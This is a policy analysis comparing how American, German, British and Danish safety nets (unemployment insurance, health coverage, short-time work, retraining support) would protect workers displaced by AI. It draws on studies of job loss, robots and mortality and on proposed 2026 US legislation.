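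Retraining counts if it takes up enough hours, which suits people who may have to learn a new occupation because theirs is shrinking. But a short online course would fall far below the threshold, and so would a few freelance jobs a month unless they brought in $580.

States can ask to exempt counties from Medicaid's work requirement if unemployment there is at least 8% or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4.0%, the threshold is 6%. The exemption is meant for places where a mine or factory closes. If AI displaces copywriters and customer service staff in many cities at once, few counties will reach the threshold, even if those occupations have hardly any openings.

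Arkansas tried a similar work requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost Medicaid within months before a court stopped the program. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers et al., 2019), a survey of low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states, found no increase in employment. Most of the people subject to the rule were already working enough or should have been exempt, and many had not heard of it or did not know how to report their hours. Displaced workers with irregular freelance income could easily run into the same problem, and two checks a year will increase the risk.

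### Britain, Denmark and Germany

In Britain and Denmark the right to health care depends on residence, so people keep it when they are laid off. England charges many working-age adults for prescriptions and dental care but waives the charges for many people on low-income benefits. Denmark gives everyone on its population register free family doctor and hospital care, but adults pay part of the cost of medicines and dental care. Some employers in both countries also provide private insurance, which a laid-off worker may lose. That loss matters in England because patients there often wait months for planned operations.

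Germany's public health insurance depends on contributions that workers and employers share. When a worker becomes unemployed, the Federal Employment Agency pays the whole contribution for as long as it pays unemployment insurance benefits, and the worker stays with the same insurer. Children remain covered at no extra charge. People who later move to means-tested support also keep their health insurance, and the state pays for it.

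The German system has some gaps. People whose unemployment insurance benefit has run out, and who have too much in savings for means-tested support, must pay their own health insurance contributions unless a spouse's insurance covers them. Employees who earn more than €77,400 a year in 2026 can leave the public system for private insurance. If they lose their jobs, most of those under 55 return to public insurance automatically. Older ones generally stay private, and the employment agency contributes no more than public insurance would have cost. A privately insured 57-year-old engineer could therefore have to pay part of the premium each month, but that would be a fraction of what an American pays under COBRA.

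### What insurance protects and what it doesn't

Among American adults in 2024, 38.6% of the uninsured delayed or skipped care or medicine because of cost, compared with 17.0% of people with private insurance, according to Tolbert and colleagues. Health care debt was also more common among the uninsured (62%) than the insured (44%). Both gaps exist partly because uninsured people are poorer to begin with. Since many insured people also have health care debt, staying insured doesn't always keep an American family out of it.

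In 2008 Oregon had room for only some of the people who wanted Medicaid and drew names at random, which allowed a cleaner test of what insurance does. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker et al., 2013) compared the lottery's winners and losers about two years later. Medicaid almost eliminated catastrophic medical bills and reduced the share of people who screened positive for depression by about nine percentage points, but it did not significantly improve blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. For a displaced worker, this suggests that insurance reliably protects a family's finances and probably helps with low mood, while its effects on physical health may be slower or smaller.

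### Deaths after plant closures

Losing a job can damage health for reasons that have little to do with access to doctors. This effect is hard to measure because sick people are also more likely to lose their jobs. Economists therefore study plant closures and mass layoffs, in which healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together.

Sullivan and von Wachter's *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to federal death records up to 2006. It focused on long-serving men who left firms that were losing at least 30% of their workforce. Browning and Heinesen's *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (2012) used registers of the whole Danish population from 1980 to 2006 to compare men whose plants closed with similar men whose plants stayed open. Eliason and Storrie's *Does Job Loss Shorten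 Life?* (2009) followed the men and women who lost their jobs in any of Sweden's workplace closures in 1987 and 1988.

| | Soon after the job loss | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, men | Death rate 50–100% higher in the first year | Still 10–15% higher each year after 20 years |
| Denmark, men | Risk of death 79% higher in the year of the closure, 35% over four years | 11% higher over 20 years |
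| Sweden, men | Risk of death 44% higher over four years | No effect |
| Sweden, women | No effect on overall mortality | No effect |

If the long-run American increase in death rates lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier. Few men of that age die in any given year, so even a doubling of the death rate in the first year means a small number of extra deaths.

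Danish men kept their health care after the closure, but their risk of death rose about as much in the first year as that of the men in Pennsylvania, so lost insurance is unlikely to explain most of the early American deaths. The causes of death also support this conclusion. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among men and women in the Swedish study. In Denmark, the increases included suicide, alcohol-related disease, traffic accidents and circulatory disease. Free hospital treatment can help with heart disease, but it comes late for most of the other causes.

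The studies aren't comparable enough to rank the three countries, however. Many of the Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs while the steel industry was collapsing, whereas the Swedish workers lost theirs during a boom, when new jobs were easy to find. Some of the Pennsylvania firms were shrinking rather than closing, so managers could choose whom to dismiss and may have chosen less healthy workers, which would exaggerate the American effect. The Danish evidence is also mixed, since an earlier study by Browning, Danø and Heinesen (2006), which used a 10% sample of the population, found no rise in hospital admissions for stress-related disease after job loss.

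Losing income may raise displaced workers' mortality more than losing medical care does. In Pennsylvania, the workers whose earnings fell most also had the largest increases in mortality. Danish and Swedish benefits replaced much of displaced workers' lost pay for a time, but none made up for a permanently worse job.

### Robots and deaths in middle age

These studies cover job losses of every kind, while *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) looked at automation specifically. It compared local areas of the United States between 1993 and 2007, when some acquired many industrial robots and others few, depending on their industries. An area may install robots because its factories are already in trouble, which would confuse cause and effect. The study therefore predicted each area's robots from how quickly the same industries adopted them in Europe, where local American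 problems had no influence.

One more robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly 4 per 100,000 women of that age. Suicides rose among middle-aged men, and drug overdose deaths rose among men of all working ages and women in their twenties. The researchers estimate that automation accounted for about 12% of the growth in overdose deaths among working-age adults over the period.

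Safety nets seem to have reduced the effect. In states with more generous Medicaid and unemployment benefits, robots led to smaller increases in suicides and overdose deaths among middle-aged men. This is the most direct evidence available that welfare state design can reduce deaths from automation, but it is weaker than the main finding. O'Brien and colleagues also found smaller effects in states with higher minimum wages and stronger unions. These tended to be the same states that had generous benefits, so the data can't show which policy was responsible. The study period also ended years before the Medicaid expansion, so the study compared programs that excluded most adults without children.

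The deaths rose most in middle age, whereas AI has so far reduced employment mainly among people in their early twenties. People that young rarely die of heart disease but can die of overdoses and suicide. The study also counted everyone in the affected areas, including people who had never worked in a factory. Robots lowered wages and employment across whole towns. AI would do similar damage only if its job cuts were as geographically concentrated, but Goldman's list of affected work, from customer service to graphic design, includes occupations found in nearly every large city.

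## United States: unemployment insurance and the 2026 plans to extend it

The designer's family could have received much more or much less than its $400 a week after her layoff, because each state writes most of its own rules for unemployment insurance. Congress created the program in 1935 as a joint system in which the federal government sets some conditions and pays for administration, while the states collect most of the payroll tax and decide who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300. Washington State's maximum was over $1,100 a week for up to 26 weeks, or more than $28,000. For a software developer who had earned $160,000 a year, the maximum weekly benefit replaced 9% of previous pay in Florida and about 36% in Washington.

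### Who gets benefits

Applicants need enough recent earnings from an employer, must have lost the job through no fault of their own, and must be looking for work. Someone who resigned or broke the employer's rules usually gets nothing, and in some states accepting a voluntary buyout counts as resigning.

States usually count earnings from the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, which leaves out the most recent three to six months. If a graduate starts a first job in October 2026 and loses it in April 2027, only the last quarter of 2026 counts, despite six months of work. Many states require earnings in at least two quarters, so they would reject the claim unless they also accept a more recent period, as most states now do.

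People who have never had a job can't qualify for unemployment insurance, and neither can most freelancers, since no employer pays the unemployment tax for them. Both groups face competition from AI.

In most recent years, a little over a quarter of unemployed Americans have received state benefits. In 2019 the share ranged from about a tenth in North Carolina to more than half in New Jersey. The national share is low partly because only about half of the unemployed have lost a job, while the rest resigned, are returning to the labor force or have never worked. Some job losers have also used up their weeks of benefits or never apply.

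*Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, points to a newer problem. In 2026 data, benefit claims did not rise along with unemployment. One would expect this if employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying more off, because failing to get hired does not entitle someone to benefits. Weekly claims, which many forecasters watch for early signs of a recession, could therefore miss much of the displacement caused by AI. New claims ran at about 211,000 a week in 2026, according to *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026), a brief from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights.

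### Why employers contest claims

A firm's payroll tax rate depends on how much its former workers have drawn in benefits, an arrangement called experience rating. Many states calculate it from a reserve ratio:

reserve ratio = (taxes the firm has paid − benefits its former workers have drawn) ÷ taxable payroll

Employers with a lower ratio pay a higher tax rate. Experience rating discourages layoffs and limits how much stable employers subsidize seasonal ones. But it also gives firms a financial reason to dispute claims, for example by telling the state that a worker resigned. Some large employers hire specialist companies to do this. Workers can appeal, but that takes time, and someone with rent due may give up.

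Experience rating also works badly for automation. If a firm with 100 employees replaces 40 of them with software, and each of the 40 draws $400 a week for 26 weeks, the state's fund pays out $416,000. In a state that taxes only the first $7,000 of each salary, as California does, the 60 remaining jobs bring in $22,680 a year at a tax rate of 5.4%. The firm would need more than 18 years to cover the cost, so other employers would pay most of it. A firm that stops hiring graduates instead of laying off workers pays nothing extra.

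### Robots, wages and generous states

Because states differ, researchers can test whether benefits help when machines take over work. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compared local labor markets between 2000 and 2007. Like the study of robots and deaths, it used European robot adoption to rule out the effect of local slumps.

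Brollo called a state generous if its maximum weekly benefit multiplied by its maximum number of weeks was above the median in 2000. The estimate then comes from an equation of this form, leaving out the control variables:

change in wages = β × robots + δ × generous + α × (robots × generous)

Here "robots" is the increase in robots per 1,000 workers, and "generous" is 1 in generous states and 0 in the others. β is the effect of robots in the less generous states, and α is how much that effect differs in generous states.

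On average, one more robot per 1,000 workers, roughly the increase over the whole period, lowered hourly wages by about 0.8% and the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points. Employment fell by similar amounts in states with more and less generous unemployment benefits, but wages fell about two thirds less in the more generous states. This difference was concentrated among workers without a college degree. Robots also raised the poverty rate by about 0.3 points. More generous unemployment benefits did not reduce this increase, but areas with higher cash assistance for poor families avoided it.

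Brollo explains this by arguing that benefits gave displaced workers time to find a job that suited their skills instead of taking the first one offered. The data can't confirm this directly because they record average wages in an area, not who moved into which job. In 2000 nearly every state limited benefits to about 26 weeks, so states differed mainly in the size of the weekly check. A bigger check can also give workers more time to search, because their savings last longer, but the study provides little evidence on whether more weeks of benefits would help.

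Another possible explanation is that generous benefits discouraged the lowest-paid workers from working at all, which would raise the average wage of those who remained. Brollo replies that employment would then have fallen further in the generous states, and it didn't. Other state policies are harder to rule out. Brollo argues that, to explain the result, such a policy would have to protect wages while leaving employment unchanged. A higher minimum wage might do that, and O'Brien and colleagues ran into the same problem.

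The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over well to workers displaced by AI. The gains went to workers without degrees, who probably depended more on the benefit. Many of the people whose work AI can do have degrees and earn well above the level at which state benefits stop rising.

### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

On October 23, 2026, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren released a plan to set national minimum standards. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require states to comply by 2028.

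| | Now | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Longest regular benefit | States decide: 12 weeks in Florida, 26 in most states | At least 26 weeks |
| Weekly benefit | Typically about half of earlier pay, up to a cap | At least 75% of weekly pay in the best recent quarter, up to a cap |
| Cap on the weekly benefit | States decide | At least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage |
| Earnings that count | Often not the latest three to six months | Must include the latest completed quarter if the worker would otherwise fail to qualify |
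| Looking for part-time work | Some states refuse benefits | Enough to seek 20 hours a week, or half of previous hours |

For most office workers, the cap would matter more than the 75% replacement rate. If a state chose the lowest permitted cap, two thirds of the average wage, everyone earning more than 89% of the average would get the same check. The average earner would get 67% of previous pay, and someone earning twice the average would get 33%. That is a larger share than Denmark pays high earners, though for a quarter as long. In a state where the average wage is $1,400 a week, the designer would get $933 a week instead of $400.

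Benefits would also last longer in a downturn. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as doubling the limit to 52 weeks, and Blake gives the trigger as an unemployment rate of 8.5%. The new bill builds on the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which Wyden and six colleagues introduced the year before. Under that earlier bill, an average unemployment rate of 5.5% over three months, in a state or nationally, would add 13 weeks to the regular 26. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%, for a maximum of 78 weeks in total. If the new bill keeps that structure, its maximum is well above the 52 weeks in the news reports.

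Under the 2025 bill, the federal government would pay for all of the extra weeks, and states could not charge them to employers' tax records. Employers would then have no tax reason to contest the extra weeks, though they would still have one to contest the initial claim.

Automatic extensions would be an improvement on waiting for Congress to act in a crisis, but AI displacement might never trigger them. With unemployment at 4.0%, reaching 8.5% would require nearly eight million more people to be unemployed, and even 5.5% would require about two and a half million. Goldman has counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI. The 2025 bill also had a more sensitive trigger that started extra weeks of benefits when the national rate rose half a point above its lowest level of the past year. It would respond to a sudden jump, but if AI raised unemployment by a quarter of a point each year, it would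 stay off, and people in the affected occupations would get only the regular 26 weeks.

The draft adds a "jobseeker allowance" for people outside regular insurance, including gig workers. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer Reintroduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance*. This could be the most important part of the plan for young people, because it might reach graduates who never got a first job. Congress covered freelancers once before, through a temporary program in 2020 and 2021, after weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million. The program reached millions of people, but states had trouble checking who was entitled because there was no employer to confirm past work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to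 $135 billion. Checks for a permanent program could be built in advance, but it would still need a definition of unemployment for people who set their own hours.

The draft also includes "transition wages" for people who retrain after AI or other technology displaces them. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support and cites a report in the congressional newspaper Roll Call of income support lasting up to two years. A pilot program would help with tuition, and a companion tax on data centers would help pay for aid to workers.

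The advocacy groups NELP, the Economic Security Project and Employ America endorsed the plan, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The plan needs Republican votes to get through the committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

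### Two other designs

The labor-backed Economic Policy Institute in Washington published *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, by Mary Beech, two days before the senators published their plan. Much of it also favors higher benefits for longer and common eligibility rules, but it puts more weight on how the system treats claimants. Beech wants to align employers' incentives with workers' access to benefits, and to build better data systems for helping people while they look for work. She is wary of a separate program for AI layoffs, partly because it would be hard to decide who qualifies.

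In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting people who lose a job choose between the state's unemployment insurance fund and one run by a union or worker center that the government has certified. The state would give the chosen fund enough money to cover the benefits, and the fund would also help with job search and retraining. Payroll contributions from employers and workers would finance the plan, along with federal subsidies, and funds could charge members for additional services.

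The argument for having unions pay out unemployment benefits is that the safety net and the labor movement have weakened together. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth, so few workers have any say in how their employer introduces AI. Paying out benefits would put unions in contact with workers they otherwise never reach, as it does in the Nordic countries where unions run such funds. A union would probably also be better than a lone claimant at fighting an employer's challenge to a claim.

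The plan's main weakness is that unions have few members among the designers, copywriters and software developers whom AI affects. Unions would often first contact these workers after they had lost their jobs, too late to bargain over the software. Opponents would also object to giving unions public money and a recruiting channel. Hertel-Fernandez cites a poll in which at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against, but the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which is promoting the plan, helped run the poll. Changing the administrator doesn't raise or extend the benefit, so Hertel-Fernandez also wants broader reforms.

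### Do longer benefits slow the return to work?

The standard objection to longer benefits is that people search less hard for work while they receive them. Evidence on individual claimants supports this, and the effect is moderate. In April 2011 Missouri cut the length of its benefits at short notice, and because federal extensions depended on the state's limit, new claimants lost 16 weeks in total. Johnston and Mas (2018), in *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply*, compared people who filed just before and just after the cut. Each month of lost benefits shortened the time out of work by about a quarter of a month, almost the same as the IFS review's estimate of just under a week per extra month.

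At that rate, raising Florida's limit from 12 weeks to 26 would keep a typical claimant out of work three or four weeks longer and provide up to 14 more weeks of income.

Estimates for the whole economy are much further apart. Johnston and Mas calculated that Missouri's cut lowered the state's unemployment rate by almost a full percentage point, which implies that the extra job seekers found work without taking it from others. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) found that the Great Recession extensions, from 26 weeks to as many as 99, raised national unemployment by at most 0.3 points. States got extra weeks when their unemployment rate passed certain levels, but the first published rates were often wrong. The paper could therefore fairly compare states that got longer benefits only because of such an error with states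 that had the same true rate.

The second estimate seems the better guide to a national extension because it draws on many states instead of one, but the question isn't settled. If jobs are scarce, a person who searches less may only leave a job for someone else to take. This would likely be true of copywriters competing for a shrinking number of copywriting jobs, but not of a copywriter who could move into a trade that is short of workers.

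Supporters of longer benefits reply that more time to search helps workers find jobs that suit them better. Brollo's wage result is consistent with this, but most of the studies in the IFS review are not. The stronger case for longer benefits is that people need money to live on while they look for work. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey cited by Equitable Growth, 37% of Americans said they couldn't cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

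### When there is no similar job to return to

Unemployment insurance works best for someone who will soon find similar work with another employer. Equitable Growth argues that it isn't equipped for broader shifts in the labor market, because benefits are partial, depend on past wages, and were meant to cover a gap between jobs. Claimants must also accept "suitable work", which at first usually means a job like the old one, but many states widen the definition as the weeks pass. A copywriter may then have to take a much lower-paid job or lose the benefit.

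Under federal law, people in state-approved training can't lose unemployment benefits for failing to look for work. But 26 weeks of benefits don't cover a two-year nursing course. The transition wages in the Wyden plan are meant to fill this gap. Many of the other bills in Congress concentrate on the training itself, but a free course is of limited use to someone who has no income while taking it.

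*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, raises two doubts about such bills: governments may not be able to tell reliably which layoffs AI caused, and training programs may not grow fast enough if job losses come quickly. It also warns that preparing for losses that never arrive would waste money. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify waiting. This argument is convincing for general unemployment insurance, since most of the cost arises only if people lose their jobs, and a better benefit helps them whatever the cause. It is less convincing for large retraining programs, where the government has to guess now which occupations will still be hiring in two years.

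## Germany: protection earned by a work record

Germany supports workers both before and after a layoff. Dismissing workers is slow and expensive, and the state subsidizes firms that cut hours or retrain people instead. Workers who lose their jobs anyway get an insurance benefit based on their past pay, then a means-tested one if they are still out of work. Most of this protection depends on having held a job with social insurance contributions, so it covers a 50-year-old engineer much better than a graduate looking for a first job.

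### Insurance first, basic support second

About 33.5 million employees pay into unemployment insurance, splitting a contribution of 2.6% of pay with their employers. Workers qualify if they have contributed for at least 12 of the 30 months before they claim. The benefit is 60% of take-home pay, or 67% for parents, and how long it lasts depends on the worker's age and the length of their work record.

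| Months of contributions | Minimum age | Longest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | 6 months |
| 24 | none | 12 months |
| 30 | 50 | 15 months |
| 36 | 55 | 18 months |
| 48 | 58 | 24 months |

A graduate who loses a first job after 11 months receives no unemployment insurance benefit. Workers who resign, or who sign a termination agreement without good reason, usually lose 12 weeks of benefit. This rule could affect people displaced by AI, because German employers often use such agreements to cut staff and avoid disputes over dismissals.

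The second tier is tax-financed basic support, called Grundsicherungsgeld since July 2026. It requires no prior contributions and has no fixed time limit. A single adult gets €563 a month and partners get €506 each, according to tuenews (2026), a Tübingen news service. The state also covers reasonable rent and heating.

The July reform made this tier harder to reach for people with savings. Until then, a single claimant could keep €40,000 during the first year. The new limits apply from the first day. Landkreis Leipzig's *Änderungen im SGB II ab 1.7.2026* lists them as €5,000 up to age 30, €10,000 for people in their thirties, €12,500 for people in their forties and €20,000 from 50. A 35-year-old web designer with €30,000 in the bank would have to spend €20,000 before getting any help. The reform also put job placement ahead of training, although Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Reform of the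 basic security benefits for jobseekers comes into force* (2026) notes that training should remain available where it offers better long-term prospects.

The insurance reaches fewer people than its reputation suggests. *Haushaltsplan 2026*, the budget of the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), assumes 929,000 recipients among 2.9 million unemployed people, or 32%. That is not far above the American share, but most of the other two thirds in Germany can fall back on basic support, while many unemployed Americans have no equivalent.

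### Why German firms are slow to dismiss

In firms with more than ten employees, workers with more than six months' service can challenge a dismissal in court. A firm may dismiss people because software now does their work, and judges rarely question that business decision. But the employer has to show that the worker couldn't fill another vacancy in the company, if necessary after reasonable retraining. It also has to choose fairly among workers in comparable jobs, considering age, years of service, dependents and severe disability. In practice, firms often dismiss young recent hires first.

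Employees in workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, a body that represents them in dealings with management. A dismissal is void if the employer didn't consult the council beforehand. When a company with more than 20 employees plans large cuts, the council can insist on a "social plan", which typically includes severance pay. The council also has a say over software capable of monitoring staff, and since 2021 it has been able to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, but it can't veto the purchase of an AI system. Only about four in ten private-sector employees have a works council, and small firms rarely have one.

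European researchers interviewed in *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* (Schaefer, 2026) expect slow firing and union bargaining to soften the effects of AI. But slow firing usually comes with slow hiring, which matters most to people who don't have a job yet.

### Short-time work in one firm

Under short-time work, a firm cuts hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Suppose a machine builder with 90 employees loses a large order and has only three days of work a week for 36 of them. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules the firm would have to follow.

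1. The firm uses up other options, such as the overtime that workers have saved in their time accounts.
2. It agrees on the cut in hours with the works council, if there is one.
3. It notifies the employment agency and shows that the drop in work is temporary, has economic causes and costs at least a third of the staff more than 10% of their pay.
4. Each month it pays wages for the hours worked, adds the short-time benefit and claims the benefit back from the agency.
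5. This can go on for up to 12 months. Afterwards the agency checks whether the firm met the conditions.

The benefit is 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. Suppose each of the 36 workers is single and normally earns €4,000 a month, or roughly €2,600 after tax and contributions. Working three days a week, each earns €2,400, or about €1,710 after deductions. The benefit is 60% of the €890 gap, or €534, so each worker takes home about €2,240, which is 86% of the usual amount, while working 60% of the usual hours.

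The firm's wage bill falls by €57,600 a month, but it must pay social insurance contributions on most of the missing wages, about €500 per worker. The agency pays out about €19,200. If the firm had instead dismissed 14 people, which would save about the same number of hours, and all of them had claimed unemployment insurance, the agency would have paid around €32,000 a month at its average cost per recipient. Short-time work therefore costs the agency less only if at least nine of the 14 would otherwise have been drawing benefits. If most of them would have found new jobs quickly, the agency spends more on keeping them at the firm than it would have spent on unemployment benefits.

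### How many jobs short-time work saved

Germany's short-time work scheme became famous in 2009, when output fell by about 5% and unemployment hardly rose. In a 2011 OECD study, Hijzen and Venn estimated that the scheme had saved over 200,000 jobs by the autumn of 2009. The government had extended the maximum duration of support from 6 months to 18 and then 24, but these extensions probably contributed little. In *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (2016), Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues found that the permanent rules saved jobs at low cost because firms could count on them as soon as orders fell, but that the extra generosity added during the crisis had no effect.

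An average of 2.85 million people received the short-time work benefit in 2020, compared with 60,000 in 2019. At the height of the pandemic, a third of all employees worked in places that used the program, and about one in six was on reduced hours. The program cost €22.1 billion that year, partly because the agency also refunded the contributions that firms normally pay. The pandemic was the best case for short-time work, since restaurants and factories reopened.

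Critics usually object that the subsidy keeps people in jobs that will not return and away from employers who need them. Brinkmann and colleagues found considerable support for this objection. They linked monthly records of every German workplace in the scheme from 2009 to 2021 to their employees' later careers. When a firm used up its months of benefit, more of its workers left, and nearly all of the additional leavers moved straight to another employer. This held even where unemployment was high.

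For a cleaner test, they used a surprise decision in December 2012 that doubled the maximum length of short-time work from 6 to 12 months. Firms that had started after June got the extra months, while those that had started just before did not. A year later, workers in the two groups were about equally likely to be out of work, with a difference of 0.3 percentage points and a standard error of 1 point. But over four years, pay grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more in the firms with the longer subsidy. The researchers infer that firms without it held down wages to avoid layoffs, so the extension mostly subsidized pay that workers would otherwise have given up. In individual records from 2020 and 2021, short-time work also had little apparent effect on total employment, since people on it were more likely to stay with their employer but correspondingly less likely to be working for another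 one.

This is evidence against long extensions but not against the basic scheme, because both groups of firms in 2012 had at least six months of support. German firms and works councils can bargain over pay, and Brinkmann and colleagues think the same extension might save more jobs where wages are more rigid, as in Italy.

Short-time work can do little for workers displaced by AI as long as the agency enforces the condition that the drop in work is temporary. A publisher that replaces its proofreaders with software doesn't meet that condition. A translation agency losing clients to AI is a harder case, because in the first months the owner and the official handling the application may be unable to tell its lost orders from an ordinary slump. If the agency approves such firms, their workers could spend a year waiting for orders that don't return.

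### When the job is gone for good

A related benefit, transfer short-time pay, covers permanent cuts. Workers in a restructuring firm typically end their contracts and move to a temporary "transfer company", which employs them for up to 12 months while it helps them train and look for work. The agency pays the same 60% or 67% of lost take-home pay. Since the workers are still formally employed, they keep their full right to unemployment insurance afterwards. A 45-year-old with two years of contributions could therefore get two years of support after her department closed, one in the transfer company and one on unemployment insurance.

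Transfer companies look like a good fit for AI displacement, but few people use them. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit has budgeted for an average of 14,700 recipients in 2026, up from 10,600 in the 2025 plan, and for €300 million in spending, almost twice what it spent in 2024. The increase reflects a clear rise in restructuring notices, and the budget doesn't attribute it to AI. Transfer companies usually come out of negotiations over large layoffs, so they do little for someone whose small employer lets two people go.

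The state also pays firms to retrain people who still have jobs. Employers finance most workplace training themselves, as the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) notes. For longer courses that go beyond the needs of the current job, the agency covers the full course fee in firms with fewer than 50 employees, half in mid-sized firms and a quarter in those with 500 or more. It also refunds part of the wages. Since April 2024, firms have also been able to use the qualification allowance if structural change means that at least a fifth of their staff need new skills (a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees). Workers train during working hours, and the agency replaces 60% or 67% of the take-home pay they lose. The firm pays for the course and needs an agreement with the works council or the union.

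Spending on training for employed workers rose from €893 million in 2024 to €1.23 billion in 2025, nearly a quarter more than planned, and the agency has set aside €1.52 billion for 2026. This spending is still small next to the €26.5 billion spent on unemployment insurance benefits in 2025. The qualification allowance has an advantage over the American retraining bills because the employer, not the government, has to judge which skills will be needed. But it helps only people whose employer wants to keep them.

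The evidence on training and other support for people already out of work is fairly good. IAB (2026), the agency's research institute, examined people who received help in 2023 and 2024. On average, every type of measure raised the chance of having an unsubsidized job a year later. Courses that teach one part of a recognized occupation had comparatively large effects. This is somewhat at odds with a reform that puts placement first, though in a January speech the government also promised an extra €4 billion for training (Bundesregierung, 2026).

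### Robots in German factories

The best evidence on how these institutions handle automation is about industrial robots. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records to follow 402 German districts and their workers from 1994 to 2014. Nobody counts robots by district, so they predicted them from each district's mix of industries:

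predicted robots per worker = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationwide)

Car making added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers, so a district with a fifth of its jobs in that industry would get over 20 more robots per 1,000 workers from it alone. The average district got 4.6. Like the American robot studies, this one based its estimates on robot adoption in other rich countries.

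Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs. Over the same period, service employment in the affected districts grew by about as much, mainly in firms that sell IT, cleaning or security services to other businesses, so total employment didn't change. With the study's more cautious way of calculating margins of error, neither the manufacturing estimate nor the service estimate is clearly different from zero.

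Workers already in German manufacturing in 1994 became more likely to stay with their employer where robots spread. About three quarters of this effect came from people who moved to a different occupation in the same plant, usually one with better pay and less routine work. Workers from the 1994 group also had more trouble finding a job at another factory, but the two effects nearly cancelled out. The group accounts for only about a sixth of the fall in manufacturing employment.

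Young people who entered the labor market after 1994 account for just over half, because factories hired fewer of them. Service jobs replaced most of the jobs they would have had, and in the affected districts more of them went to university and fewer completed an apprenticeship. It is unclear whether they ended up worse off, and Dauth and colleagues think they may even have gained in the long run.

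Some incumbent workers had large losses that the average does not show. The study also followed 720,562 manufacturing workers for 20 years. Workers in industries with many new robots (the 75th percentile) earned less over the whole period than those in industries with few (the 25th percentile). The average difference was about 9% of one year's pay, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For machine operators, the loss was 41% of a year's pay. Workers who stayed at their original plant earned more, while those who had to leave earned less and rarely caught up.

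German incumbents seem to have fared better than Americans for two reasons. Each robot displaced about half as many manufacturing workers as in the United States, and other employers nearby created enough jobs to make up for the loss. Part of the first difference may come from the institutions described above, since an employer that can't easily dismiss a welder has good reason to retrain the welder. In districts with above-median union membership, the tendency to keep workers was twice as strong as in other districts, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimates are imprecise and strong unions may coincide with other local advantages. German carmakers were also growing exporters, so they had work for the people they kept.

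Dauth and colleagues conclude that protecting incumbents shifts displacement onto the young. Their regional comparison does not fully fit this conclusion, because young entrants lost fewer factory jobs in highly unionized districts than in others. Strong protection may have reduced the total loss instead of only shifting it onto the young.

Several things that helped in the case of robots may be missing with AI. Robots arrived over two decades, so firms had time to shrink by not replacing people who retired. A car plant can give a welder other work, but a call center or translation agency may have none to offer its staff. Young people found jobs in the growing business services sector, including IT, where AI is now spreading fastest. More of them also went to university instead of taking apprenticeships, which prepared them for the office jobs in which American employers have cut entry-level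 hiring.

### Who falls outside

Fixed-term workers pay contributions and can claim unemployment insurance if they have worked long enough, but dismissal law hardly helps them, because the employer can let the contract run out. Temporary agency workers are in a similar position. In the 2009 recession, many factories sent them back to their agencies while putting permanent staff on short-time work. People with "mini-jobs", which pay up to €603 a month in 2026, don't contribute to unemployment insurance, so these jobs don't entitle them to unemployment benefits or short-time pay.

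Most freelance translators and illustrators have no unemployment insurance. They can join voluntarily, but only within three months of starting their business and if they were recently insured as employees. Those who missed the deadline must rely on basic support when they run out of work, and must first spend most of their savings.

Young people's protection depends heavily on how they enter work. An apprenticeship counts as insured employment, so a bank clerk whose employer doesn't keep her on after three years of training can claim up to 12 months of unemployment benefit, though it is a percentage of her low trainee pay. A university graduate who never found a first job usually has no claim, because ordinary student jobs are exempt from unemployment insurance. Basic support may not be available either. Job centers treat people under 25 who live with their parents as part of the parents'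 household, so the child of two teachers will probably get nothing.

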